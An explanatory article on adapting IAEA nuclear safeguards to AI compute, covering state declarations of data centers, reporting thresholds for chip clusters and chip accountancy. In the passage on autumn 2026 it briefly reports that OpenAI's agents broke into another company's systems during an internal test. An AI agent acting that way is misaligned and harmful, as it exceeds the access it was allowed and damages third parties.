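# Nuclear safeguards as a model for declaring and inspecting AI data centers

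## What nuclear safeguards verify and why they are proposed for AI computing

Nuclear safeguards are the legal and technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep their commitments on nuclear material. States report what material they hold and where, and inspectors check the reports. Since 2023, some AI executives and researchers have suggested a similar arrangement for advanced AI, in which states would declare the data centers that train and run AI models and outside inspectors would check them. These inspectors would mostly track specialized computer chips instead of uranium and plutonium.

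### Why fissile material is the hard step

A fission bomb needs material that can sustain a fast chain reaction, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, neither of which can be mined. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that fissions readily, and weapon designers want close to 90 percent. Uranium-235 behaves chemically like the much more common uranium-238 and is only about 1 percent lighter, so an enrichment plant has to pass uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which raises the concentration slightly. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. A reprocessing plant must then dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and separate the plutonium from it.

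Enriching uranium and producing plutonium both require large plants and usually take years. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its roughly $2 billion at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 percent at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades, and design work can be done in an ordinary office. Inspectors therefore monitor fissile material, because even a state with excellent physicists cannot build a bomb without it.

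Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and the centrifuges that produce this fuel can also produce weapons material. Banning centrifuges would mean banning much of the nuclear power industry. Verification instead lets states keep their enrichment plants while inspectors check what the plants produce.

### The treaty bargain and the inspectors' task

The main rule that inspectors check comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the parties' promises. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. All other parties promise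 not to make or acquire such weapons and to accept safeguards. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. All parties, including the five, also promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

The treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. The five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes have voluntary agreements with the IAEA instead.

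A state without nuclear weapons meets its obligations through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA defines this as an agreement in which the state accepts safeguards on all source material (such as natural uranium) and all special fissionable material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities, on its territory or under its control anywhere. The IAEA has the right and the obligation to apply these safeguards. The state keeps accounts of its material, reports stocks and movements, and gives the IAEA design information about its facilities. Inspectors compare the reports with the operators' books, count and measure the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Earlier agreements covered only particular reactors, materials or shipments, so a state could have one plant inspected while another was not covered.

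In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA pursues three objectives:

1. To detect any diversion of declared nuclear material at declared sites. An operator might, for example, remove spent fuel from a storage pond and leave dummies in its place.
2. To detect any undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared sites. An enrichment plant could run unreported uranium through its centrifuges at night.
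3. To detect any undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state as a whole, such as a secret enrichment plant.

Each objective has a fairly direct counterpart in AI: chips that disappear from a declared data center, a forbidden computation inside one, and a data center that nobody declared. The third is the hardest to detect in both fields. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991, the problem of undeclared sites led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

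Safeguards are easy to confuse with neighboring activities, some of which the IAEA also supports.

| Activity | Purpose | Who does it in the nuclear field | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Verify that a state keeps its undertakings about nuclear material | IAEA inspectors | Checking declared chips and their use |
| Safety standards | Prevent accidents and limit the harm they do | National regulators, with standards from the IAEA | Testing models for dangerous behavior |
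| Physical security | Prevent theft and sabotage | States and plant operators | Protecting chips and model files from thieves and hackers |
| Export controls | Decide who may buy sensitive goods | Supplier governments | US restrictions on sales of advanced chips |
| Limits on weapons | Cap or abolish arsenals | The states that sign the treaty | Limits on which AI systems anyone may build |

The NPT links safeguards to export controls. Its parties may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material. But stopping a shipment of centrifuges at customs is still export control rather than safeguards, and safeguards inspections, such as counting fuel rods, do not reduce the risk of a meltdown.

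AI companies use "safeguards" to mean protections that keep a model from doing harm, as when OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that ran "with reduced safeguards" during a test. Here the word always has the IAEA's meaning.

### Chips, data centers, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. These operations make up most of an AI model's computation, and engineers count them in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second and draws up to 700 watts. Newer chips are faster. "Compute" is the general word for computing resources, measured as a rate (FLOP per second) or a total (FLOP).

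A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers along with their power supply, cooling and network. Large AI data centers hold tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, connected by fast links so that many can work on one problem. A hundred thousand H100 chips draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. The owner of the building may rent the chips to a customer, even one in another country, so ownership records do not show who is using them.

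Training is the computation that produces a model. Computers process large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs improve. A single training run can occupy a whole data center for weeks or months. For example, 100,000 H100s that achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed together perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

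Inference is the computation that uses a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model answers questions for millions of people, so the total is large. Inference can run on the same chips as training, and an operator can switch a group of chips between the two by changing only the software, with no change visible from outside. A centrifuge plant presents a similar problem because it can make either reactor fuel or weapons material, but its product is a physical substance that inspectors can sample.

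Why watch compute at all, and not the models themselves? Part of the answer is that direct inspection of a model does not yet work well enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025 by independent scientists, judged current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. The brief then gave five reasons for working through compute:

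- Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, cannot do without it. The amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, a rate that compounds to a thousandfold in five years.
- Large computing clusters are physical and therefore easier to detect than data or algorithms.
- Suppliers can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.
- Compute is measurable.
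- Few companies are involved. One manufacturer, TSMC, made about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

These reasons are not equally strong. Chip manufacturing is concentrated now, but that could change. Chips are also politically contested because they can be withheld, as the Board acknowledged, and some governments already restrict their export. Counting a state's chips establishes how much it could compute, but not what it computed. Still, data and algorithms do worse on nearly every one of these points, which explains why most proposals begin with chips. Whether chips are enough like nuclear material is a separate dispute.

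### From an "IAEA for superintelligence" to the Security Council

The best-known early version of the proposal came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In May 2023 its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Projects above some threshold of capability or compute would come under an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They added that tracking compute and energy use could help. The proposed powers go well beyond safeguards, since IAEA inspectors do not license reactors and cannot order one to close.

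In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Akash Wasil (2024), a researcher on AI and national security, wrote that the IAEA's clearest lesson is its method of verification. He noted that some proposals would have inspectors monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Most of the article concerns the model's weaknesses, above all that the IAEA depends on powerful states to act on what its inspectors find. Wasil also pointed out that the agency was founded after the use of atomic weapons had made the danger plain to everyone, while experts still disagreed about the threat from AI.

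The Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief moved the discussion from institutions to methods. It described a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and computing providers check for this notice before granting access. It also considered verification devices inside the chips. Expert opinion on their feasibility ranged from production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility". In September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited nuclear arms control as a precedent for rules on AI (UN News, 2025).

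By autumn 2026 the discussion had become urgent. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. On 23 September Altman briefed the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that he called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable and argued that companies should not train models without a strong case that people will keep control of them. He had three requests:

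- common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries can compare evidence and verify compliance;
- rapid and accurate reporting of AI incidents;
- secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts can share threats and vulnerabilities.

This differs from the 2023 proposal. The fairly detailed list in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) includes no inspection agency and no limit on chips or computation. Altman came closest to invoking the nuclear precedent when he recalled that rival countries had cooperated before over a powerful new technology, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The written plan behind the speech, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, focused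 on standards, common measurements and incident reports. Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026) reports that the plan would coordinate the world's AI safety institutes through a center in the US Commerce Department.

Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, went further toward verification at the same meeting. Xinhua reported that he asked for systems that let states assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments, and for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

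By then, alternatives to the IAEA model were also under discussion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body patterned on the US regulator that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body would write standards for companies, whereas the IAEA verifies states' promises. Political support for global regulation was also weak in Washington. The day before Altman spoke, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. An inspector who counts chips could check such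 limits only indirectly.

### Three rules that inspectors might check

Safeguards check whether a state is keeping a commitment it has already made. An inspector who finds ten tonnes of enriched uranium at a declared plant has found no violation if the records match and the material is in peaceful use. The NPT makes diversion to weapons a violation. The IAEA carried out its first inspection in 1962, before the NPT existed, to check a narrower promise, typically that a state would not put a particular reactor or shipment of fuel to military use. Inspection can therefore begin before there is a universal treaty, but it requires a promise of some kind, and no treaty yet limits how many AI chips a state may hold or how much training it may do.

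What would the promise be? Three candidates, in rising order of severity, serve as examples from here on.

The mildest proposal is a declared inventory of chips. Every state would report the number, type, location and owner of all AI chips above a stated performance level, and update the report when these changed. A state could own any number of chips and use them for any purpose. It would break the rule only by hiding chips or filing a false report, so inspectors could do their work without learning what the chips compute.

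A ceiling on training runs would forbid any run above a set total of operations. A weaker rule would permit large runs after advance notice, much as the Scientific Advisory Board described. Counting chips would not be enough to verify either rule, because fewer chips can reach the same total by running longer. If the ceiling were 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the 100,000 chips in the earlier calculation could cross it in a month, and 10,000 of them could cross it in under ten months. Inspectors would also need to know how long the chips had worked on the same model and whether the developer had split the run among several sites.

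The most severe is a halt, under which nobody would train new frontier models until the parties agreed to resume, though existing models could stay in use. Some proposals allow an exception. Wasil discusses the "Island" plan of the investor Ian Hogarth, later chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, under which one secure international laboratory would do the most advanced research and states would prohibit it everywhere else. A halt is simple to state, since there is no permitted amount of frontier training to measure. But the data centers would stay open for inference, and an inspector walking through one would see the same busy chips whether or not the operator was complying.

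## Declaring facilities: what a state would have to report about its data centers

A chip inventory, a ceiling on training runs and a halt would all begin with a state's declaration, a formal report that lists its data centers and describes what they contain. Nuclear inspectors have worked from similar reports for half a century. The rules for those reports are in INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints.

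### What a state reports about its nuclear plants

Under INFCIRC/153, the state makes the declaration, even when private companies own the plants. If a company keeps false books, the state has sent the IAEA a false report and must answer for it. Each state therefore has to run a national accounting system for its nuclear material. The system records what plants receive, produce, ship and lose, compares the sender's figures for each shipment with the receiver's, and sets the procedures for stocktaking. IAEA inspectors check the findings and take their own measurements, without repeating all of the national authority's work.

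How much IAEA inspectors inspect depends partly on the quality of the country's system for accounting for nuclear material, including whether plant operators are functionally independent of that system. A government that owned its largest AI data centers would do badly on this criterion because it would both run the chips and count them.

The state's first inventory covers all the material under the agreement and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. Reports of later changes are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes happen. Design information describes each facility: its purpose, capacity and location, the layout of its important equipment, how material moves through it, and the operator's accounting procedures. Inspectors use this information to decide where to measure and where to put seals and cameras.

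The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job. If a state considers some drawings especially sensitive, inspectors can study them on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors compare the material entering with the material leaving. Both arrangements would suit a data center operator who treats the network layout as a trade secret.

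Inspectors may also visit a plant to compare the building with its plans, normally with at least a week's notice. This is called design information verification. They might look for a pipe that is missing from the drawings and could carry material around a measuring point. In a data center, they would compare the halls, transformers, cooling equipment and cable routes with the declaration. If the declared computers need 28 megawatts and the transformers can supply 80, inspectors would have good reason to ask why, though the operator may just be planning to expand.

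Under the original safeguards rules, states had to send the IAEA design information only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant, so they could legally spend years building one without declaring it. Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz this way when an opposition group exposed the site in 2002, and Iran argued that its declaration was not yet due. The IAEA's Board had approved a stricter rule in 1992, requiring states to report a plant once they decide to build it or authorize its construction, but Iran had not accepted that rule.

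AI companies can finish a site much faster than nuclear builders can. Elon Musk's xAI says it fitted out its first Colossus site, in a disused Memphis factory, in 122 days in 2024. A rule for data centers would therefore have to cover conversions of existing buildings as well as new construction. Inspectors might have only four months to see a site before its chips were running.

### Exemptions and small holders

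INFCIRC/153 lets a state ask for small amounts of material to be exempt. The limits are one kilogram of special fissionable material, ten tonnes of natural uranium, and twenty tonnes each of thorium and of the most depleted uranium. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts toward the one-kilogram limit at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment, so 80 kilograms of 5 percent reactor fuel count as one kilogram. All these limits apply to the state as a whole, not to each laboratory.

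Many states have so little nuclear material that full reporting would be wasted effort. Since 1974 they have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures. Under the original version, a state did not have to send an initial inventory or admit inspectors. The IAEA's Board concluded in 2005 that this was a weakness. The revised protocol requires states to send the inventory and admit inspectors, and a state cannot use it once it has decided to build a nuclear facility.

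An AI agreement would face the same question, since most states have no large AI data center. The original protocol would work poorly, because a company that wanted to train a model unnoticed could choose a small state with cheap electricity and no inspectors. The revised version would work better, because the lighter rules would end with the decision to build a large data center, before the first chips arrived.

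### Which nuclear tools could carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programs. Some rely on what states report, some on what inspectors collect in the field, and others on further sources such as news reports and trade databases. Krawec looked for an AI counterpart to each tool, both for the development of models and for compute, and judged it on four kinds of feasibility:

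- technical: how complex the tool would be to build;
- institutional: whether it needs cooperation among states or one actor could start alone;
- political: who would be interested, willing and able to use it;
- temporal: whether it could be ready within about a year or would take years or decades.

The study discusses three tools in detail and gives them different overall ratings. It rates an open-source database high. The IAEA's version searches the web for news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, adds new material twice a day and tags it by country and facility. Analysts then correct the tags and discard irrelevant material. An AI version could track model releases, patents and shipments of computing hardware, and independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company.

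Voluntary reporting received a medium rating. Since 1993, states have been able to tell the IAEA about trade and materials that their agreements do not cover. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, summaries of compute use, announcements of participation in outside audits, and specific results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Voluntary reporting would work only as long as companies were willing to do it.

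A hardware inventory report would itemize a data center's chips, other processors, servers, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, much as a nuclear plant itemizes its material. Companies would send the report in confidence to a central authority. Krawec considers the idea sound but thinks it unlikely to happen soon, because no such authority exists and nobody could compel the companies to report.

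These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and they mostly reflect how soon someone could start using each tool, not how much inspectors would learn from it. A database of news reports can show that a data center exists, but not whether it holds 20,000 chips or 30,000. The inventory could show that, and it is not technically difficult to compile because operators need most of the information to run their sites.

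The IAEA does not compel companies to report either. States promise to report, then use their own laws to get the information from companies. The low rating therefore reflects only the lack of a similar promise for AI.

### A specimen declaration

The table shows what a declaration might contain for an invented data center with 20,000 H100 chips in State Y. Firm A, from State X, owns it. The largest customer is a developer in State Z.

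| Line | Specimen entry | Precedent in INFCIRC/153 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Address, coordinates and a plan of two halls | Yes: location and general layout |
| Owner | Firm A, registered in State X | Partial: a business name and address |
| Operator | Firm A's subsidiary in State Y, with a named inventory manager | Yes: who is responsible for accountancy |
| Tenants | 3,100 customers, one of which has reserved 12,000 chips for a year | None |
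| Power capacity | 40 MW grid connection, 28 MW of computing equipment | Yes: nominal capacity |
| Chips | 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers, with a list of serial numbers | Yes: an inventory with identifying data |
| Network layout | 10,000 chips in each hall, 400 Gbit/s per chip, and the speed of links between halls and to other sites | Partial: layout of equipment and flow of material |
| Planned changes | 8,000 more chips from March | Yes: advance notice of modifications |

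Inspectors can check some entries in the declaration against others. For example, 20,000 H100s can draw 14 megawatts, and the rest of the equipment in the racks can roughly double that, so a total of 28 megawatts is plausible. They would check the serial numbers as part of accountancy.

The tenants line has no precedent in nuclear safeguards because customers do not rent centrifuge plants and run them remotely. One company may own the fuel in another's reactor, but the operator still runs the reactor. A data center customer can rent thousands of chips by the hour and decide what they compute from another continent.

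Declaring the network layout is closer to nuclear practice. A network plan shows which chips could work together, much as drawings of a reprocessing plant show where plutonium could go. Chips with slow connections between them can run models that answer users' questions well, but they are much less useful for a large training run.

Whether inspectors could ask for every item in a declaration would depend on what the state had promised. To verify a chip inventory, they would need each data center's location, owner, operator, chips and planned changes, with power as a cross-check. Under the minimum-information rule, they would have little reason to ask about tenants. They would have a reason if the state had promised to limit the size of training runs, because they would need to know who had used many connected chips for a long time. Each item on Krawec's longer list, which includes storage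 and cooling systems, would also need a justification.

### Reporting rules for data centers

The United States came close to requiring declarations from its own companies. President Biden's October 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make anyone with a large computing cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

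The proposed rule covered clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, with network links between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from the order's interim figure of 100. Reaching 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second takes about 100,000 H100 chips at their usual training speed. With less precise, 8-bit numbers, the H100 runs twice as fast, so about 50,000 would be enough. The proposal did not specify which number format to count. Companies would have reported every quarter, including their plans for the next six months, and then had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

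The example data center falls well below this limit, but its 20,000 chips, running at 40 percent of maximum speed, could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under five months. The proposal partly dealt with this by also requiring companies to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever the size of the cluster.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. The 2024 survey is still relevant to Krawec's low rating because it was mandatory and needed no international authority. But the department justified its proposal as a study of the industries that support national defense, and the answers would have gone to the US government in confidence, with no foreign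 inspector seeing them.

A second American scheme used access to chips as an incentive. In autumn 2024 the Commerce Department opened its validated end-user program to data centers abroad. Approved sites could receive advanced chips without a separate export license for each shipment. In return, applicants had to describe the site, its security and its customers, and accept on-site reviews by US officials. The program is an export control, but its reporting requirements resemble a declaration and include something like the tenants line.

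The scheme's position has been unsettled since 2025. That January, the department published a worldwide licensing framework for chips with its own routes for data centers. In May it told its enforcement officials not to apply the new requirements, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. On 13 March 2026 the department withdrew an unpublished draft of new rules. Freifeld (2026) reported that people familiar with that draft found it quite burdensome, although the department had said it would not repeat the "burdensome" Biden framework. A former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration.

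The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year, along with their owner, operator, location, floor area and installed power. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. At the specimen's 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 500 kilowatts corresponds to about 350 H100s. The directive covers ordinary data centers as well as AI ones and does not require them to report what chips they contain. Inspectors would get a useful list of addresses but could not tell which sites matter for AI.

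By far the lowest threshold comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this threshold to the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

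The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the ceiling on training. On optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so an undeclared one would be impractical for a prohibited run. The threshold is also high enough to exclude nearly all hobbyists. However, Scher and colleagues expect onlyrelatively large data centers, those with 10,000 chips, to be relatively easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on honest reporting of the smallest clusters it covers.

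States would have 120 days to submit a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. They would update it at least every 90 days. The register would not list tenants, since the draft leaves it to separate checks at the data center to establish what the chips are doing.

The draft also requires 14 days' notice before a state moves chips, close to the two weeks that INFCIRC/153 normally requires for larger exports of nuclear material. It goes further than nuclear practice because the treaty's technical body would have to approve each transfer, whereas the IAEA may not hold up a shipment. The body could also order states to gather their chips into fewer sites.

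| Rule | Reporting starts at | Approximate number of H100s | Who reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | States, to a treaty body | Proposal |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of computing equipment | 350 | Owners and operators, to a European database | In force |
| US cluster rule | More than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 | Companies, to the Commerce Department | Never final |

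### Hard cases for a size threshold

A state that wanted to keep 10,000 H100s off the register could leave them all in one building under the US threshold. It would have to split them among about 28 sites under the EU's threshold or 625 under MIRI's, with each site just below the limit. Chips at separate sites exchange data more slowly, which hampers training. Better methods could reduce this disadvantage, which is why the MIRI draft would also restrict research on training across many sites.

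Whether a state must report a group of data centers depends on what counts as one cluster. Six copies of the specimen data center, with 120,000 chips in total, would have exceeded the US threshold if links faster than 300 gigabits per second had joined them. With links of 200 gigabits per second, they would have counted as six separate clusters, each too small to report. Scher and colleagues use a broader definition, under which chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they are networked to work on the same task. Their draft also forbids states to break up clusters or rotate chips among sites to avoid the rule.

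INFCIRC/153 addresses splitting by adding quantities together. A state must give notice of an export above one effective kilogram, a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment, and smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together toward that threshold. The exemption limits also apply to the state as a whole. A similar rule for chips might exempt small clusters only up to a national total of, say, 20,000 chips. But a large country could reach that total without anyone cheating, since 1,250 laboratories with 16 chips each would be enough. A limit for each owner would be fairer to large countries, though an owner could divide its chips among shell companies.

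A cloud site raises a different problem, because its size does not show who is using it. The specimen has 3,100 tenants, and many would come and go between quarterly reports. A full list would reveal the operator's customers and soon be out of date. The operator could instead name only tenants that hold more than 1,000 chips for longer than a week and give a total for the rest. That would identify the developer with 12,000 chips, unless it split them among a dozen accounts in different names. To prevent this, the operator would have to verify its customers' identities, much as banks do, and the state would have to check the operator's work, but nuclear accounting systems offer little guidance on how to do so.

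Ownership across borders is simpler, at least for the hardware. Nuclear safeguards apply by territory, so under the same rule State Y would declare the data center, whoever owned it. State X would report exporting the chips and State Y would report receiving them, so that inspectors could match the two reports. The proposed US rule instead applied to American firms and their foreign branches. It did not mention foreign subsidiaries, so a firm that owned its overseas data center through a local subsidiary might not have had to report it.

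The developer in State Z is harder to cover with a declaration, because it could train a model on 12,000 chips in State Y without owning or importing any of them. If State Z had promised to keep its companies below a limit on training, the run might break that promise, yet Z would have no data center to declare. Nuclear agreements also cover activities under a state's control abroad. A similar clause might apply if Z's government directed the work, but it would fit a private company's rental contract much less well. An agreement could instead require states to report large computing contracts that their companies sign abroad. Inspectors could then compare State Z's list of contracts with the tenants listed in State Y's declaration.

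## Counting chips as inspectors count nuclear material

After a state declares its nuclear material, inspectors have to check that it is there. They use material accountancy, which is like stocktaking in a warehouse, where staff compare the records with what is on the shelves. The method suits chips better than plutonium because inspectors can count chips exactly. But they would also have to confirm that each chip is the one on the list, and keep their count valid while technicians replace parts every day.

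### The material balance

Nuclear accountants divide a plant into material balance areas. The IAEA defines these as areas where staff can determine how much material enters or leaves in each transfer, and can measure what is inside when necessary. A small plant may be a single area, while a large one may have several, with boundaries where measurement is easy, such as a doorway or a pipe between two tanks.

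At the end of each period, usually a year, the operator takes stock and calculates:

**material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory**

Receipts include every increase, such as plutonium formed in a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as waste and radioactive decay. The first three terms give the amount that should be present, and the closing inventory is the amount staff find. A positive result means material is missing, and a negative one means staff found more than the records show.

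In a data center, each hall could be one accounting area and the spare parts store another. Moving a chip from a hall to the store would count as a shipment from one and a receipt by the other, so inspectors could trace a discrepancy to a particular room. They would have to check receipts from outside against the suppliers' records, which would link the data center's accounts to a separate system for tracking chips from the factory.

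### Why plutonium never adds up exactly

Nuclear material is in item form when it consists of units that staff can identify individually, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums. It is in bulk form when it is a liquid, gas or powder, or a mass of small pellets that aren't individually numbered. Most reactors are item facilities, where fuel assemblies arrive and leave whole. Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk.

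In a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through tanks and pipes in solution. To find out how much plutonium is in a tank, staff measure the volume of solution, send a sample to a laboratory to determine the concentration, and multiply the two. Both measurements have errors. Some plutonium also sticks to pipes and filters, where staff can only estimate the amount. The measured total therefore almost never matches the records exactly, even when no plutonium has been diverted.

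The IAEA lists the error it expects when operators close the material balance at each type of facility, based on experience up to the 1970s. The expected error is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for waste stores. These are standard deviations, so the actual error should exceed them about one time in three.

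A measurement uncertainty of 1 percent amounts to about 80 kg a year at a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium annually. That is ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, inspectors would typically consider a discrepancy significant only above two or three times that amount, 160 or 240 kg, because a lower limit would cause too many false alarms. If a state removed 80 kg over the year, the discrepancy would exceed even the 160 kg limit only about one time in six.

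Published figures for Japan's Rokkasho plant give a similar result, although estimates of its plutonium output vary. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The campaign group SRS Watch (2023) cited the Japanese utilities' figure of 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at that rate. WISE, an antinuclear organization, put the output at around nine tonnes, and Sekiguchi (2014) put it at four. The lowest figure may count only the isotopes that fission readily. A 1 percent error would be 66 kg, 90 kg or 40 kg, enough for at least five bombs on any of these estimates.

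Rokkasho's actual accounts for 2007, when the plant was running on a trial basis, look much better. According to the balance published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, the plant began the year with 737 kg of separated plutonium, separated another 1,880 kg, and ended with 2,612 kg. After subtracting waste and decay, about 1.3 kg was unaccounted for. But 1 percent of the year's output was 19 kg, so such a small discrepancy could be partly luck, because a real loss and a measurement error in the opposite direction can cancel out. The balance also covered only plutonium that had already been separated, and not the spent fuel, which is harder to measure.

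CNIC's *Data*, a commentary on Japan's plutonium accounts for 2004, said that small yearly discrepancies can accumulate. In January 2003, for example, Dawn reported that Japan's older plant at Tokai had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the fuel was originally estimated to yield. That difference is enough for about 25 bombs. An official blamed most of it on poor measurement and miscalculation, which is probably right, but the accounts alone could not prove it.

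Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculated that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a bomb's worth of plutonium about once a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. Calculating the material balance more often helps, because the plant that processes 8 tonnes a year processes only about 670 kg a month, and a 1 percent measurement error on that is less than 7 kg. However, repeating the measurement does not remove the error of an instrument that always reads slightly high, so a state could still divert a little plutonium at a time over many months.

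Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits. There is no sign that a state has exploited the weakness in the accounts. Baker (2023) reviewed the public record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found no case in which a state tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted weapons mostly built secret plants instead.

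### Chips are items, so the question is identity

Inspectors can count chips individually, without weighing them or accounting for losses from evaporation or residue in pipes. Suppose the example data center in State Y starts the year with 20,000 H100s, receives 420 and ships out 380. It should then have 20,040. If inspectors find 20,037, three chips are missing, and inspectors can identify them from the register. For item areas, the IAEA expects the difference between the records and the count to be exactly zero and investigates any other result. The cause of a discrepancy will often be innocent, such as a technician forgetting to scan a replacement, but it cannot be measurement error.

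This rules out one way of cheating. At a bulk plant, a state can remove material without falsifying the records and hope that the loss looks like measurement error. With chips, even one missing unit would show up, so to hide the removal the operator would have to leave a substitute in the rack or record a false reason for removing the chip.

The IAEA sorts substitutions by how much is missing, and its three categories apply quite well to servers. The examples here are illustrative.

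| IAEA category | Nuclear example | Data center example | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross defect: all or most of the material is missing | A drum of sand labeled as uranium oxide | A server case with no chips inside | Open it |
| Partial defect: some of the material is missing | A fuel assembly with dummy rods | A server with six of its eight chips | Count the chips inside |
| Bias defect: a small fraction is missing | Many containers, each slightly underfilled | A slightly slower chip with a faster chip's label | Run a timed calculation |

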